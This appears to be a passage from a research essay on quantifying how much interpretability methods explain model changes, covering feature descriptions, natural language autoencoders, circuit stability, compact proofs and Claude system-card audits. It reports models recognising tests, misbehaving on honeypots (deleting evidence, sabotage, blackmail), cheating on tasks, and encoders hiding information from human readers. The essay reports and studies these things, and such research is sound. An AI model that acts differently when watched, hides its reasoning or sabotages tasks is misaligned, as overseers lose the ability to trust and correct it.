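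Paulo and Belrose blame descriptions that are not specific enough, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. Llama correctly called an inactive feature inactive about 80 percent of the time. On a typical token 32,736 features are inactive, so it would wrongly predict that some 6,500 of them are active. If it also recognised 80 percent of the active features, or 26, only 0.4 percent of the features it called active would really be active. The same descriptions would score 80 percent in a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Even if Llama were right about 99 percent of inactive features, false positives would outnumber real activations by ten to one.

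The result comes from a single small model, and Llama 3 8B is far weaker than current models, which might predict more from the same descriptions. The rescaling also depended on a fairly small sample. When Paulo and Belrose instead used the real distribution of activity on the test passages, the descriptions did better than zeros. The near-zero score shows that descriptions can get decent detection scores while capturing almost nothing, but these limits mean it isn't a general estimate of how much descriptions capture.

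### Why an average score can't replace the test

In the refusal example, the analyst has only a dozen features to predict, so false alarms among thousands of others are less of a problem. The average detection score is still a poor guide to how much of the effect the descriptions capture, partly because it gives every feature the same weight. Suppose one feature accounts for 19 of the 30 points and the other eleven account for one point each. If the description of the largest feature scores 0.5, which is chance, and the other eleven are perfect, the average is 0.96. Substitution would reproduce only 11 of the 30 points, or 37 percent, assuming that the effects add up.

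Detection also doesn't measure how active a feature is. Training might double a feature's activity on the same texts that activated it before. A description of those texts would score equally well before and after training, but it would explain none of the increase. The rescaling step needs care because fitting the predictions to the later model's activity reproduces the doubling without using the description. Shuffling the descriptions among the features and repeating the test would show how much of the effect comes from rescaling alone.

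Most scores measure how well a description fits the texts that activate a feature, but those texts can be unrelated to the feature's effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, though no simple description fits the texts that activate it. They therefore also measured how well a description predicts the change in the model's output when someone strengthens the feature. These intervention scores had a slightly negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Replacing a feature's activity with the activity predicted from its description doesn't test whether the description captures the feature's effects, because the model itself turns the predicted activity into an output. If descriptions account for 30 percent of a shift in this way, people can say when the features are active, but further experiments are needed to show that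 they can also say what the features do.

### Natural language autoencoders

Another approach does without a dictionary and puts a whole activation into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic, which used it in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

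1. Run the model under study on a text, take the activation h at one layer and one token, and scale it to length 1.
2. Give h to the first copy, the verbaliser, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only the description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces an estimate h′ of the activation.
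4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce |h − h′|², and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser's more successful descriptions more likely.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be processing at the end of a text. During reinforcement learning, a KL divergence penalty keeps the verbaliser's output close to the style of those summaries.

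The main score is the fraction of variance explained, as for an SAE. It was typically 30 to 40 percent after the first stage and reached 60 to 80 percent for the NLAs of three Claude models. This is a kind of substitution test because the reconstructor receives only the words, but the score measures explained variance in the activations, not behaviour.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions also become more informative, using five tasks in which they could predict what an activation contains. Results improved during training for all three models, sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83 to 86 percent.

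They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. In one test, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Opus with the difference between the two outputs. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half of the time. In another test, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers made Opus choose odd numbers more often. These results show that the words in the descriptions are connected to something the model uses, but like other steering results, they don't measure coverage.

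Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description is closer to the substitution test. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA was applied to the layer at which earlier work had located rhyme planning.

### Fluent but false descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model saw only the description and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates and answer questions about the text. Another compared each claim in the description with the text.

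| Model under study | Right continuation chosen | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 82.7% | 76.4% |

Descriptions can be this useful and this inaccurate because they tend to get the subject right and the details wrong. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the sentence was about somebody's real name, then offered Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. Anthropic's own NLA for Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about details. (A claim that the text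 doesn't support could still be true of the model's internal state, which nobody can check in this way.)

More training doesn't reduce the rate of false claims in NLA descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved in three NLAs they trained. Lek and colleagues then rewarded descriptions for helping to remove noise from an activation instead of for predicting it outright, which limited the rise and kept most of the gain in usefulness.

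High reconstruction scores are possible even when nearly every claim is false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained initially on Claude's usual summaries and the other on summaries Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70 percent of the variance and the second 68 percent, but only 7.6 and 0.7 percent of their claims were plausible given the text. The false summaries nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, which may explain why the second NLA still scored well. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that removing the paragraph about the final token from Gemma 3 12B descriptions damaged reconstruction much more than removing the other two paragraphs. A version of the Qwen NLA that started from summaries of only the final token explained 67 percent of the variance. Much of the score may therefore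 come from naming a word that anyone could have read in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that words can identify an activation without describing what it does.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested claims one at a time by changing each to a false alternative and rebuilding the activation. In the released Qwen NLA, the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. That figure is a lower bound, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Many of the details with no detectable effect also seem to be absent from the activation, so the verbaliser may be fabricating them.

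The verbaliser and reconstructor can also develop a private code, in which false wording carries real information. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on synthetic texts. The output of a separately trained reconstructor, given the same descriptions, depended on far less of the false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in their NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the variance explained.

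Reconstruction scores cannot rule out a code that the reconstructor decodes correctly but a human misreads. If the verbaliser swapped "refuse" and "comply" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the rebuilt activations would be unchanged, but the descriptions would mislead human readers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this in general and also measures how much a reader learns from the descriptions. A judge model had to rank a true summary of a conversation above versions with one or two altered claims. Reading the transcript closed 92 to 100 percent of the gap between the judge's baseline and a perfect ranking. Reading the NLA's description closed 12 percent of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions reveal that a hint in the prompt caused the model's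 answer. A linear classifier could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Using an NLA to explain a change

As with an SAE, the share of variance that an NLA explains in one model doesn't show how much of the change between two versions it captures. Substitution could measure this directly. An analyst would run both versions on the same prompts, describe and rebuild both activations, and add the difference between the rebuilt activations to the earlier model's own activation. The analyst could then compare the share of the shift this produces with the share produced by copying in the later model's real activation at the same place. Paraphrasing the descriptions before rebuilding would help to exclude information hidden in their wording rather than expressed by their meaning. Because the verbaliser words the same activation differently each time,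 the analyst should also repeat the procedure with two descriptions of the earlier model's activation to see how large an effect arises when nothing has changed.

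## How large is the margin of error on a coverage figure?

A coverage figure is an estimate, and another team repeating the experiment would probably get a different number. At least six things could differ between the two attempts:

- the prompts on which they measure the behaviour
- the tokens at which they measure a component's effect
- the random choices the model makes as it generates its answers
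- the random seed of the dictionary's training
- the random seed of the model's own further training
- the analyst's choices, such as the layer, the measure of behaviour and the rule for picking components

Not every claim has to account for all six. Differences between training seeds matter for a claim about what a kind of training usually does, but not for an audit of one released model.

### A confidence interval for one ratio

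The medical example from Ciaperoni and colleagues shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Its coverage by removing, 65 percent, was measured on only 93 prompts. Fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the number of urgent-care recommendations from 27 to 10, a fall of 18.3 percentage points with a 95 percent interval from 8.6 to 29.0. Patching raised the number to 21, a recovery of 11.8 points with an interval from 2.2 to 20.4. The 65 percent is the recovery divided by the fall.

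Ciaperoni and colleagues give intervals for the recovery (2.2 to 20.4) and the fall (8.6 to 29.0), but not for their ratio. Dividing the smallest recovery by the largest fall gives 8 percent, and dividing the largest recovery by the smallest fall gives 237 percent. This range is too wide, because the smallest plausible recovery is unlikely to occur with the largest plausible fall. Both numbers are differences measured on the same 10 prompts, and patching probably restores recommendations mainly where fine-tuning removed them, so a sample with many such prompts would show both a large fall and a large recovery.

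The analyst therefore has to resample the numerator and denominator together:

1. Draw 93 prompts at random from the 93, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. For each prompt drawn, keep all three answers: the original model's, the fine-tuned model's and the patched model's.
3. Compute the fall and the recovery from these answers, and divide.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the ratios.

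Drawing separate samples for the fall and the recovery would break the link between them. The link appears as the last term in the approximate standard error of the coverage c,

SE(c) ≈ (1/D) √(s_N² + c²s_D² − 2c s_ND)

where D is the fall, s_N and s_D are the standard errors of the recovery and the fall, and s_ND is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together.

The published p-values are consistent with 22 prompts losing the recommendation and 5 gaining it after fine-tuning, then 16 gaining it and 5 losing it after patching. They don't show how many prompts changed both times, which affects the margin of error. The 95 percent interval for coverage, calculated with Fieller's method (a standard formula for ratios), is about 25 to 90 percent if patching changed only prompts that fine-tuning had also changed, and about 12 to 185 percent if it changed only other prompts.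 The first case is probably closer to the truth, since restoring old activations should tend to restore old answers.

Even then, the experiment can't distinguish a layer that accounts for 25% of the shift from one that accounts for 90%. It does show that the layer accounts for some of the shift, because the interval for the recovery excludes zero. A margin of 10 percentage points either way would require roughly 600 prompts in the favourable case and 4,000 in the unfavourable one.

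### Small shifts and placebo models

The formula for the standard error divides by the shift D, so halving the shift doubles the margin of error if the other quantities stay about the same. When the shift is less than about twice its standard error, the denominator could plausibly be zero, and the ratio has no finite confidence interval.

Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct medical advice as a placebo. Its urgent-care rate was 7.5 points above the original model's, with an interval from −4.3 to 18.3, so the fine-tuning may not have changed the rate. Restoring the old activations at the same layer lowered the rate by 8.6 points. Dividing this drop by the 7.5-point increase would give a coverage of 114 percent.

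Coverage can also be measured against the placebo, which scored 25.8 points above the model trained on bad advice (interval 14.0 to 37.6). If medical fine-tuning in general raises the rate by 7.5 points, the bad advice lowered it by the full 25.8 points, and patching restored 11.8 of those, or 46 percent. An analyst should therefore say which comparison a coverage figure uses.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on bad advice with three different random seeds. The urgent-care rate was between 8.6 and 10.8 percent after fine-tuning, and between 22.6 and 23.7 percent with patching, so coverage was between 65 and 74 percent. This spread is much narrower than the interval from sampling prompts. But all three models answered the same 93 prompts, so the spread doesn't show how much coverage would vary with other prompts.

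Randomness in generation adds a further error if the model picks each word by chance. With n prompts and m answers to each,

variance of the measured rate = V₁/n + V₂/(nm)

where V₁ is the variance between prompts and V₂ the average variance between answers to the same prompt. Generating more answers reduces only the second term. If a model always recommends urgent care on half of the prompts and never on the rest, a hundred answers per prompt are no better than one. Always choosing the most probable word removes the second term, but the result then applies only to that way of generating text.

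### Finding the same circuit twice

So far, the components have been fixed in advance. Usually an analyst also uses data to choose them, and a different sample can lead to a different choice. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much this matters for circuits by resampling the prompts for each task 100 times and rerunning the whole search on each sample. The search estimated each edge's effect from gradients.

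The overlap of two circuits here is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task | Model | Average overlap | Average error | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% | 2 points |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% | 2 points |
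| Indirect-object identification | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% | 5 points |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% | 5 points |
| | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% | 3 points |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% | 3 points |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% | 3 points |
| | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% | 2 points |

The overlap averaged 0.561, and the error averaged 44 percent. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72 percent of their edges. The error varied far less than the circuits did. In Llama-3.2-1B, the indirect-object circuits overlapped by only 0.39 on average, yet the standard deviation of their error was 5 points. A narrow margin of error on a score therefore doesn't mean another analyst would identify the same components.

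A low overlap score can exaggerate how much two small circuits differ. With one common setting, the indirect-object circuit in the Instruct model had only seven edges. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 5/9, or 0.56, although most of each circuit is the same.

Méloux and colleagues also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The overlap was higher, at 0.790 and 0.799, but this doesn't establish that resampling overstates the problem. On the indirect-object task, the error for Llama-3.2-1B was 15 percent on the new datasets and 66 percent on the resampled ones. The new data must therefore have differed in more than which prompts were drawn, which makes the overlaps hard to compare.

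Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. Averaging over 100 inputs would reduce that to a standard error of about 5 percent of the average. Because a circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out, even an error that small can move an edge across the cutoff. Gradient estimates of the effects varied more, with standard deviations that often exceeded the average.

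They recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight cases in the table reaches that minimum.

Coverage tends to be too high when it is measured on the same prompts used to choose the features. If an analyst tests thousands of features and keeps the dozen with the largest effects, some will have been kept by chance. The analyst can remove this bias by choosing the features on half of the prompts and measuring coverage on the other half. Repeating the choice on resampled data also shows how often each feature is chosen.

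### The token where an effect is measured

A feature can be active on hundreds of tokens, but researchers who ablate it often measure the effect only where it is most active. Each dictionary assigns its own activity levels, so researchers using two dictionaries may measure the same feature at different tokens. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) tested this with six dictionaries (SAEs) for each of two Gemma models. All six began training from the same values, so a feature in one corresponded to a feature in the others. Each differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the texts.

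Any two of the SAEs were most active on the same token for only 13.9 percent of features in Gemma 2 2B, where chance would give 3.5 percent, and 11.3 percent in Gemma 3 1B. Using more text lowered the agreement because it added candidate tokens. The dictionaries that Google released for Gemma 2 2B agreed more often, but even the best pair were most active on the same token for fewer than half of their matching features.

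Noël then estimated how much of the variation in measured effects came from apparent differences between dictionaries on particular features. These differences accounted for 7.6 percent of the variance in the 2B model and 11.9 percent in the 1B model when each dictionary was measured at tokens chosen for it alone. Measuring all six dictionaries at the same tokens reduced the shares to 0.0 and 2.4 percent. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 0.0 and 6.3 percent, so the result for the smaller model depends partly on the rule. Both rules exclude features that are never active on the same token in all six dictionaries.

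Differences between tokens matter more than differences between dictionaries. In an earlier analysis of the 2B model, variation among the tokens of a single feature made up 67.4 percent of the total variance. Stable differences between features made up 16.9 percent, and apparent disagreements between dictionaries 12.5 percent. For one measurement at one token in one dictionary, the share of the variation between features that reflects stable differences is therefore

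16.9 / (16.9 + 12.5 + 67.4) = 17 percent

Averaging over six tokens divides the last term by six and raises the share to 42 percent. When an analyst ranks features by their effect at a single token, the other terms determine most of the ranking.

Coverage, as defined here, avoids part of this problem because the analyst exchanges a feature's values at every token. The problem remains if the analyst used single-token ablations to choose which features to exchange. Noël studied only ablation in Gemma models, so the size of the effect for other methods and models is uncertain.

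The seed used to train the dictionary itself adds to the uncertainty. Noël started all six SAEs from the same values because Paulo and Belrose had found that SAEs differing only in their seed shared about 30 percent of their features. Two dictionaries could still give similar coverage with different features. To measure how much the seed affects coverage, an analyst has to train several dictionaries, pick features in each by the same rule, and report how much the coverage varies.

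### Choices that are not random

The analyst's choices can't be included in a standard error in the same way, because they aren't drawn at random. They can have larger effects than sampling. In the task of choosing a later year, Méloux and colleagues found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the same Llama model by changing how they combined effects across prompts and what they replaced activations with. The two circuits shared only three edges, although their errors were nearly equal, at 19 and 20 percent. Of the 464 edges that appeared in at least one of 330 circuits found with different settings in GPT-2 small, only seven appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits.

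Coverage also depends on how behaviour is measured. Ciaperoni and colleagues scored the medical patch in three ways. It restored 65 percent of the shift in urgent-care recommendations. A judge model rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 5, and the patch raised the average from 1.97 to 3.73. The original model scored 3.57, so coverage on this measure is 110 percent. The similarity between the patched and original models' answers rose from 0.72 to 0.83, which is 39 percent of the way to 1. All three measures are reasonable, but coverage on one is not an estimate of coverage on another.

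The way effects are scaled can even change the direction of a result. Noël compared the effects of a dictionary's rarest features with those in an untrained dictionary. The ratio was 0.68 using the raw effects of ablation, but 1.69 after dividing each effect by how much the ablation changed the activations. Both 95 percent intervals excluded 1, so either analysis alone would have looked conclusive.

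As with the type of ablation, the best an analyst can do is repeat the calculation under every defensible setting and report the range next to the confidence interval. Fixing the settings before seeing the results also helps, but this isn't always possible. Ciaperoni and colleagues moved their patch from layer 15 to layer 13 in a 4-billion-parameter model because patching layer 15 had produced some degenerate text. The change was sensible, but it meant that the model's output influenced the choice of layer.

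### What the proposed requirements leave open

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten requirements for explanations of a change, in four groups:

- **Comparability:** measure both versions in the same way, locate the change inside the model, and show that it goes with the shift in behaviour.
- **Validity:** check that the explanation holds across paraphrases and training seeds, and use placebo models to rule out the general effects of further training.
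- **Actionability:** confirm causes by intervening, and identify something a developer can change.
- **Monitoring:** find when in training the change began, link every claim to its data and settings, and make clear, calibrated claims.

The placebo requirement is especially useful because few comparisons of two model versions include a placebo. Following the whole list would also have prevented many of the problems described in earlier sections, such as counting a feature the original model already had as part of the change.

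However, the ten requirements don't include reporting a coverage figure, a residual or an interval for either, and they set no minimum number of seeds. An explanation could meet all ten and account for only 5 percent of the shift. The 10-point threshold for calling something a shift applies to the point estimate, so the medical example passes at 18.3 points even though its interval extends below 10.

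"Calibrated" also has a weaker meaning here than in forecasting. Ciaperoni and colleagues use it for claims that separate correlation from causal evidence and state their limits. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the claims they make with 90 percent confidence turn out to be right. Testing this requires many claims that someone can check.

One of their own experiments shows why the stronger meaning matters. They added "but it's probably something serious" to urgent prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The original model then recommended urgent care more often, but the model trained on bad medical advice hardly responded, and a placebo model trained on creative writing showed no statistically significant response. They conclude that the lost sensitivity was not specific to the medical training. But the interval for the difference between the two trained models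 ran from −12.9 to 7.5 points, which is compatible with a specific effect, so the data support only the weaker claim that the experiment found no evidence of one.

### Compact proofs

Another approach replaces the estimate with a guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A program calculates the bound from the model's weights and the explanation, and the bound can't exceed the true accuracy even if the explanation is wrong. The program uses the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues describe this as ablating the unexplained parts with the most harmful values they could have.

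The method was tested on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward part. According to the explanation, the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of sequences.

Running a model on all 16.8 million input sequences proves its exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and doesn't require understanding how the model works. A proof that uses the model's structure needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. It guarantees at least 95.3 percent accuracy with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation of how the model works, and the best of them guarantees at least 70.2 percent accuracy with about 2²¹ operations.

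The bound therefore measures understanding only relative to the proof's length. At a given length, a better explanation should give a higher bound. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among short proofs that reduce the attention scores to a single pattern, the bound tended to be higher for models whose scores came closer to that pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade explanations from any source on accuracy and simplicity.

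A good explanation can still have a low bound, because the worst case can be far from the typical one. Suppose the explained part of a model favours the right answer by 5 logits, and ten unexplained parts each add something between −1 and 1. If these vary independently and evenly across inputs, the model is right about 99.7 percent of the time. But a proof that uses only the range of each part has to allow for a total of −10, so it can't guarantee the right answer on any input. Gross and colleagues met this problem even in their one-layer models. When they approximated four matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

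Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The explanations from two earlier teams gave no useful bound on accuracy. A new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, and did so three times faster than checking every input. For the other networks, a bound below 95 percent could mean that the explanation fits badly or that the proof is too pessimistic. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended this work to a feed-forward layer that earlier explanations of modular addition had left unexplained.

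Each of these proofs took people a lot of work to write. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how a crosscoder trained on all the layers of one model could supply the proof automatically. The error at layer l then satisfies

error(l) ≤ K × error(l − 1) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2, an error in the first layer can grow about a thousandfold over ten layers. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave a useful bound for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model.

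Narrower guarantees exist for larger models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a method for proving that an attention head keeps its main target under small changes to the numbers that represent the input. They tested two heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting a repeated name. For the smallest changes, the guarantee held on all 60 test prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other. They extended the method to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, though their results beyond the first layer rely partly on sampled error estimates. These guarantees cover attention near one input at a time and don't bound the model's performance.

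None of these studies bounds a change between two versions of a model. That would require tight upper and lower bounds for each version. If proofs placed the later model's accuracy between 85 and 90 percent and the earlier model's between 75 and 80, the change could be anywhere from 5 to 15 percentage points. A guaranteed coverage figure would also need bounds for the patched model.

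## What do developers' audits say about how much they have explained?

Developers describe how they tested a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview include white-box audits, which examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour. Anthropic compared a later version of the model with an earlier one in all three audits, but did not give a coverage figure in any of them. It described how much it had explained in words such as "modest", or gave percentages that measure something else.

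### Features that grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) contains what the company believes was the first white-box audit of a leading model before release. The audit concentrates on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. During training, Sonnet 4.5 increasingly said that a scenario looked like a test, and models that say this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Some of Sonnet 4.5's good test results might therefore not carry over to real use.

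The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model saved partway through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They checked that it reconstructed other versions' activations about equally well. Then they ran an early version and the final model on eight sets of text, averaged each feature's activity over the tokens, and ranked the features by how much this average had increased.

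On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the ten features whose activity grew most concerned fake or fictional content. The clearest evidence came from 100 "synthetic honeypots", invented scenarios in which the model can, for example, delete evidence of its own misconduct. The researchers measured activity only on the prompts, not on the model's responses, so its remarks about being tested can't have caused the increase. The feature for fake or suspicious content grew the most, and one for machine-generated text came ninth. The rest of the top ten included features for cautious refusals, document formatting and JavaScript code. The ranking doesn't show which of these features affected the model's behaviour.

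Other features had become less active, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters. Anthropic took this as a sign of real improvement. But its steering experiments covered only directions related to evaluation awareness, so nobody knows how much this feature contributed.

The researchers also used a method that exaggerates a change without naming any component:

amplified logits = later logits + α (later logits − earlier logits)

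Setting α = 0 gives the later model, α = −1 gives the earlier one, and α = 1 doubles the difference between them. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model identify tests more often and sooner. It also made the model blunter, probably because training had reduced its tendency to flatter users. The method can therefore reveal changes that a list of features has missed, but it doesn't show what inside the model produces them.

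### Inhibiting evaluation awareness

Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 directions, one at a time, to test whether evaluation awareness affected its behaviour. Ten were SAE features, including four that had grown. The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and another calling it real. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without garbling the text.

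| Test | Sonnet 4.5 says it is a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, highest with steering | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, every direction reduced how often the model said it was being tested, but most produced misaligned actions on only 0 to 5 percent of prompts. Steering away from ten random features at the same strength as the chosen features produced no misaligned actions in 1,000 trials. This is a strong control, and it makes it unlikely that the chosen features had their effect only because the disturbance was large.

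Steering brought back 8 or 9 of the 11 percentage points that separate Sonnet 4.5 from Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, or roughly three quarters. The same calculation for research sabotage gives perhaps 5 to 15 percent. Neither figure measures coverage, because Sonnet 4 is a different model and the researchers chose the steering strength. The honeypot figure is also probably too high, because it uses the highest of 14 results on the same prompts.

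Sampling error also limits the comparison with Sonnet 4. Eight misaligned actions in 100 trials give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent, which includes Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic points out that no steered version of Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 4. The research sabotage results support this claim much more clearly than the honeypot results.

Steering the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 produced more misaligned actions than steering the final model, in some cases more than Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic infers that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to evaluation awareness. This is plausible, but another possible reason is that steering of the same strength left more of the final model's awareness in place, since the relevant features had grown. For almost all directions, steering stopped the earlier version from ever saying that it was being tested,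 while the final model was less sensitive.

### A small fraction of a different quantity

The researchers tested whether the four features that had grown also matter without steering. They generated ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts and checked whether the features' activity could predict which answers were misaligned. They used the earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned tests so often that too few other answers were left to compare.

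Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted whether the model misbehaved only slightly better than chance. The prediction was even weaker when the researchers measured activity on the prompts alone. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a "small but nonzero fraction" of the variation between trials in how likely the model was to misbehave.

The researchers measured this with ROC curves, which show how well a score separates two groups. The area under the curve is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 means no separation. An area of 0.6 would correspond to about 3 percent of the variance if the groups were equally large and their scores followed bell curves of equal width. In the test on prompts alone, all ten answers to a prompt share the same prompt activity, so that activity can explain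 only why some prompts led to more misbehaviour than others.

A small share of the variation between trials doesn't imply a small share of the change during training. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is

10 − 4f + e

where f is the activity of a feature and e stands for everything else. Training raises the average of f from 0.5 to 2 and leaves the average of e alone. The tendency falls by 6, and the feature accounts for all of it. But if f has a variance of only 0.01 within each version and e has a variance of 4, the feature explains 0.16/4.16, or about 4 percent, of the variation between trials. If f instead had a variance of 1 and the same average before and after training, it would explain 80 percent of the variation between trials and none of the change.

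Anthropic says that growth in the fake-content feature probably contributed to the decrease in misaligned behaviour during training. It also says that evaluation awareness accounts for "a portion, but not all" of the improvement over Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 on certain tests. It gives no numbers for either claim.

The researchers had both versions of the model, a dictionary that worked on both, and the features' values on the same prompts, which was most of what they needed to calculate coverage for the change during training. They could have restored the old values in the final model. But a coverage estimate from the honeypots would have been very uncertain, because the earlier version rarely misbehaved either. If it misbehaved on 3 of 100 prompts and the final model on none, the result on a single prompt would change coverage by 33 percentage points.

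### Ranks and random controls in Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic repeated both analyses for Claude Opus 4.5 later in 2025. The researchers inspected the ten features that had grown most on each test and reported the ranks of the most notable ones. A feature for storytelling prose ranked second on tests of blackmail and of framing somebody for a crime, and eighth on research sabotage. The model may have come to treat these scenarios as fiction, but the card describes the significance of the trend as unclear. The ranks also don't measure how much each feature grew, so the second feature on a list may have grown a hundred times as much as the tenth, or hardly any more.

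The steering results for Opus 4.5 were harder to interpret than those for Sonnet 4.5. In audits where another model plays out scenarios with Opus 4.5, steering away from evaluation awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour. Steering with random features had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the increase came from the disturbance that any steering causes. On tests of deception and flattery, random directions sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen ones, and some of the chosen ones made the model behave better. The blackmail test was the only one where some of the chosen directions slightly increased misaligned actions and random ones did not.

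Anthropic judged the effect of evaluation awareness to be noticeably weaker in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, but noted that the directions and tests differed. Unlike Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on scenarios much like the honeypots.

During training, Opus 4.5 increasingly said that it was being tested, ending at about the same rate as Sonnet 4.5. Yet Anthropic saw no substantial growth in the evaluation-awareness features it monitored on transcripts from reinforcement learning. This may be because the transcripts were not from the tests on which these remarks increased, or because the monitored features missed whatever caused the increase. Anthropic suspects that the increase came partly from examples that taught the model to think about the motives behind a prompt.

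### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of activity

In its April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to explain why post-training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. The researchers collected transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the base model and the post-trained model continue it. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user wanted had increased the most, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly. Selecting transcripts in which the post-trained model misbehaved may exaggerate the increases. The comparison is also difficult because the transcripts may already contain subtle misbehaviour that the base model continues.

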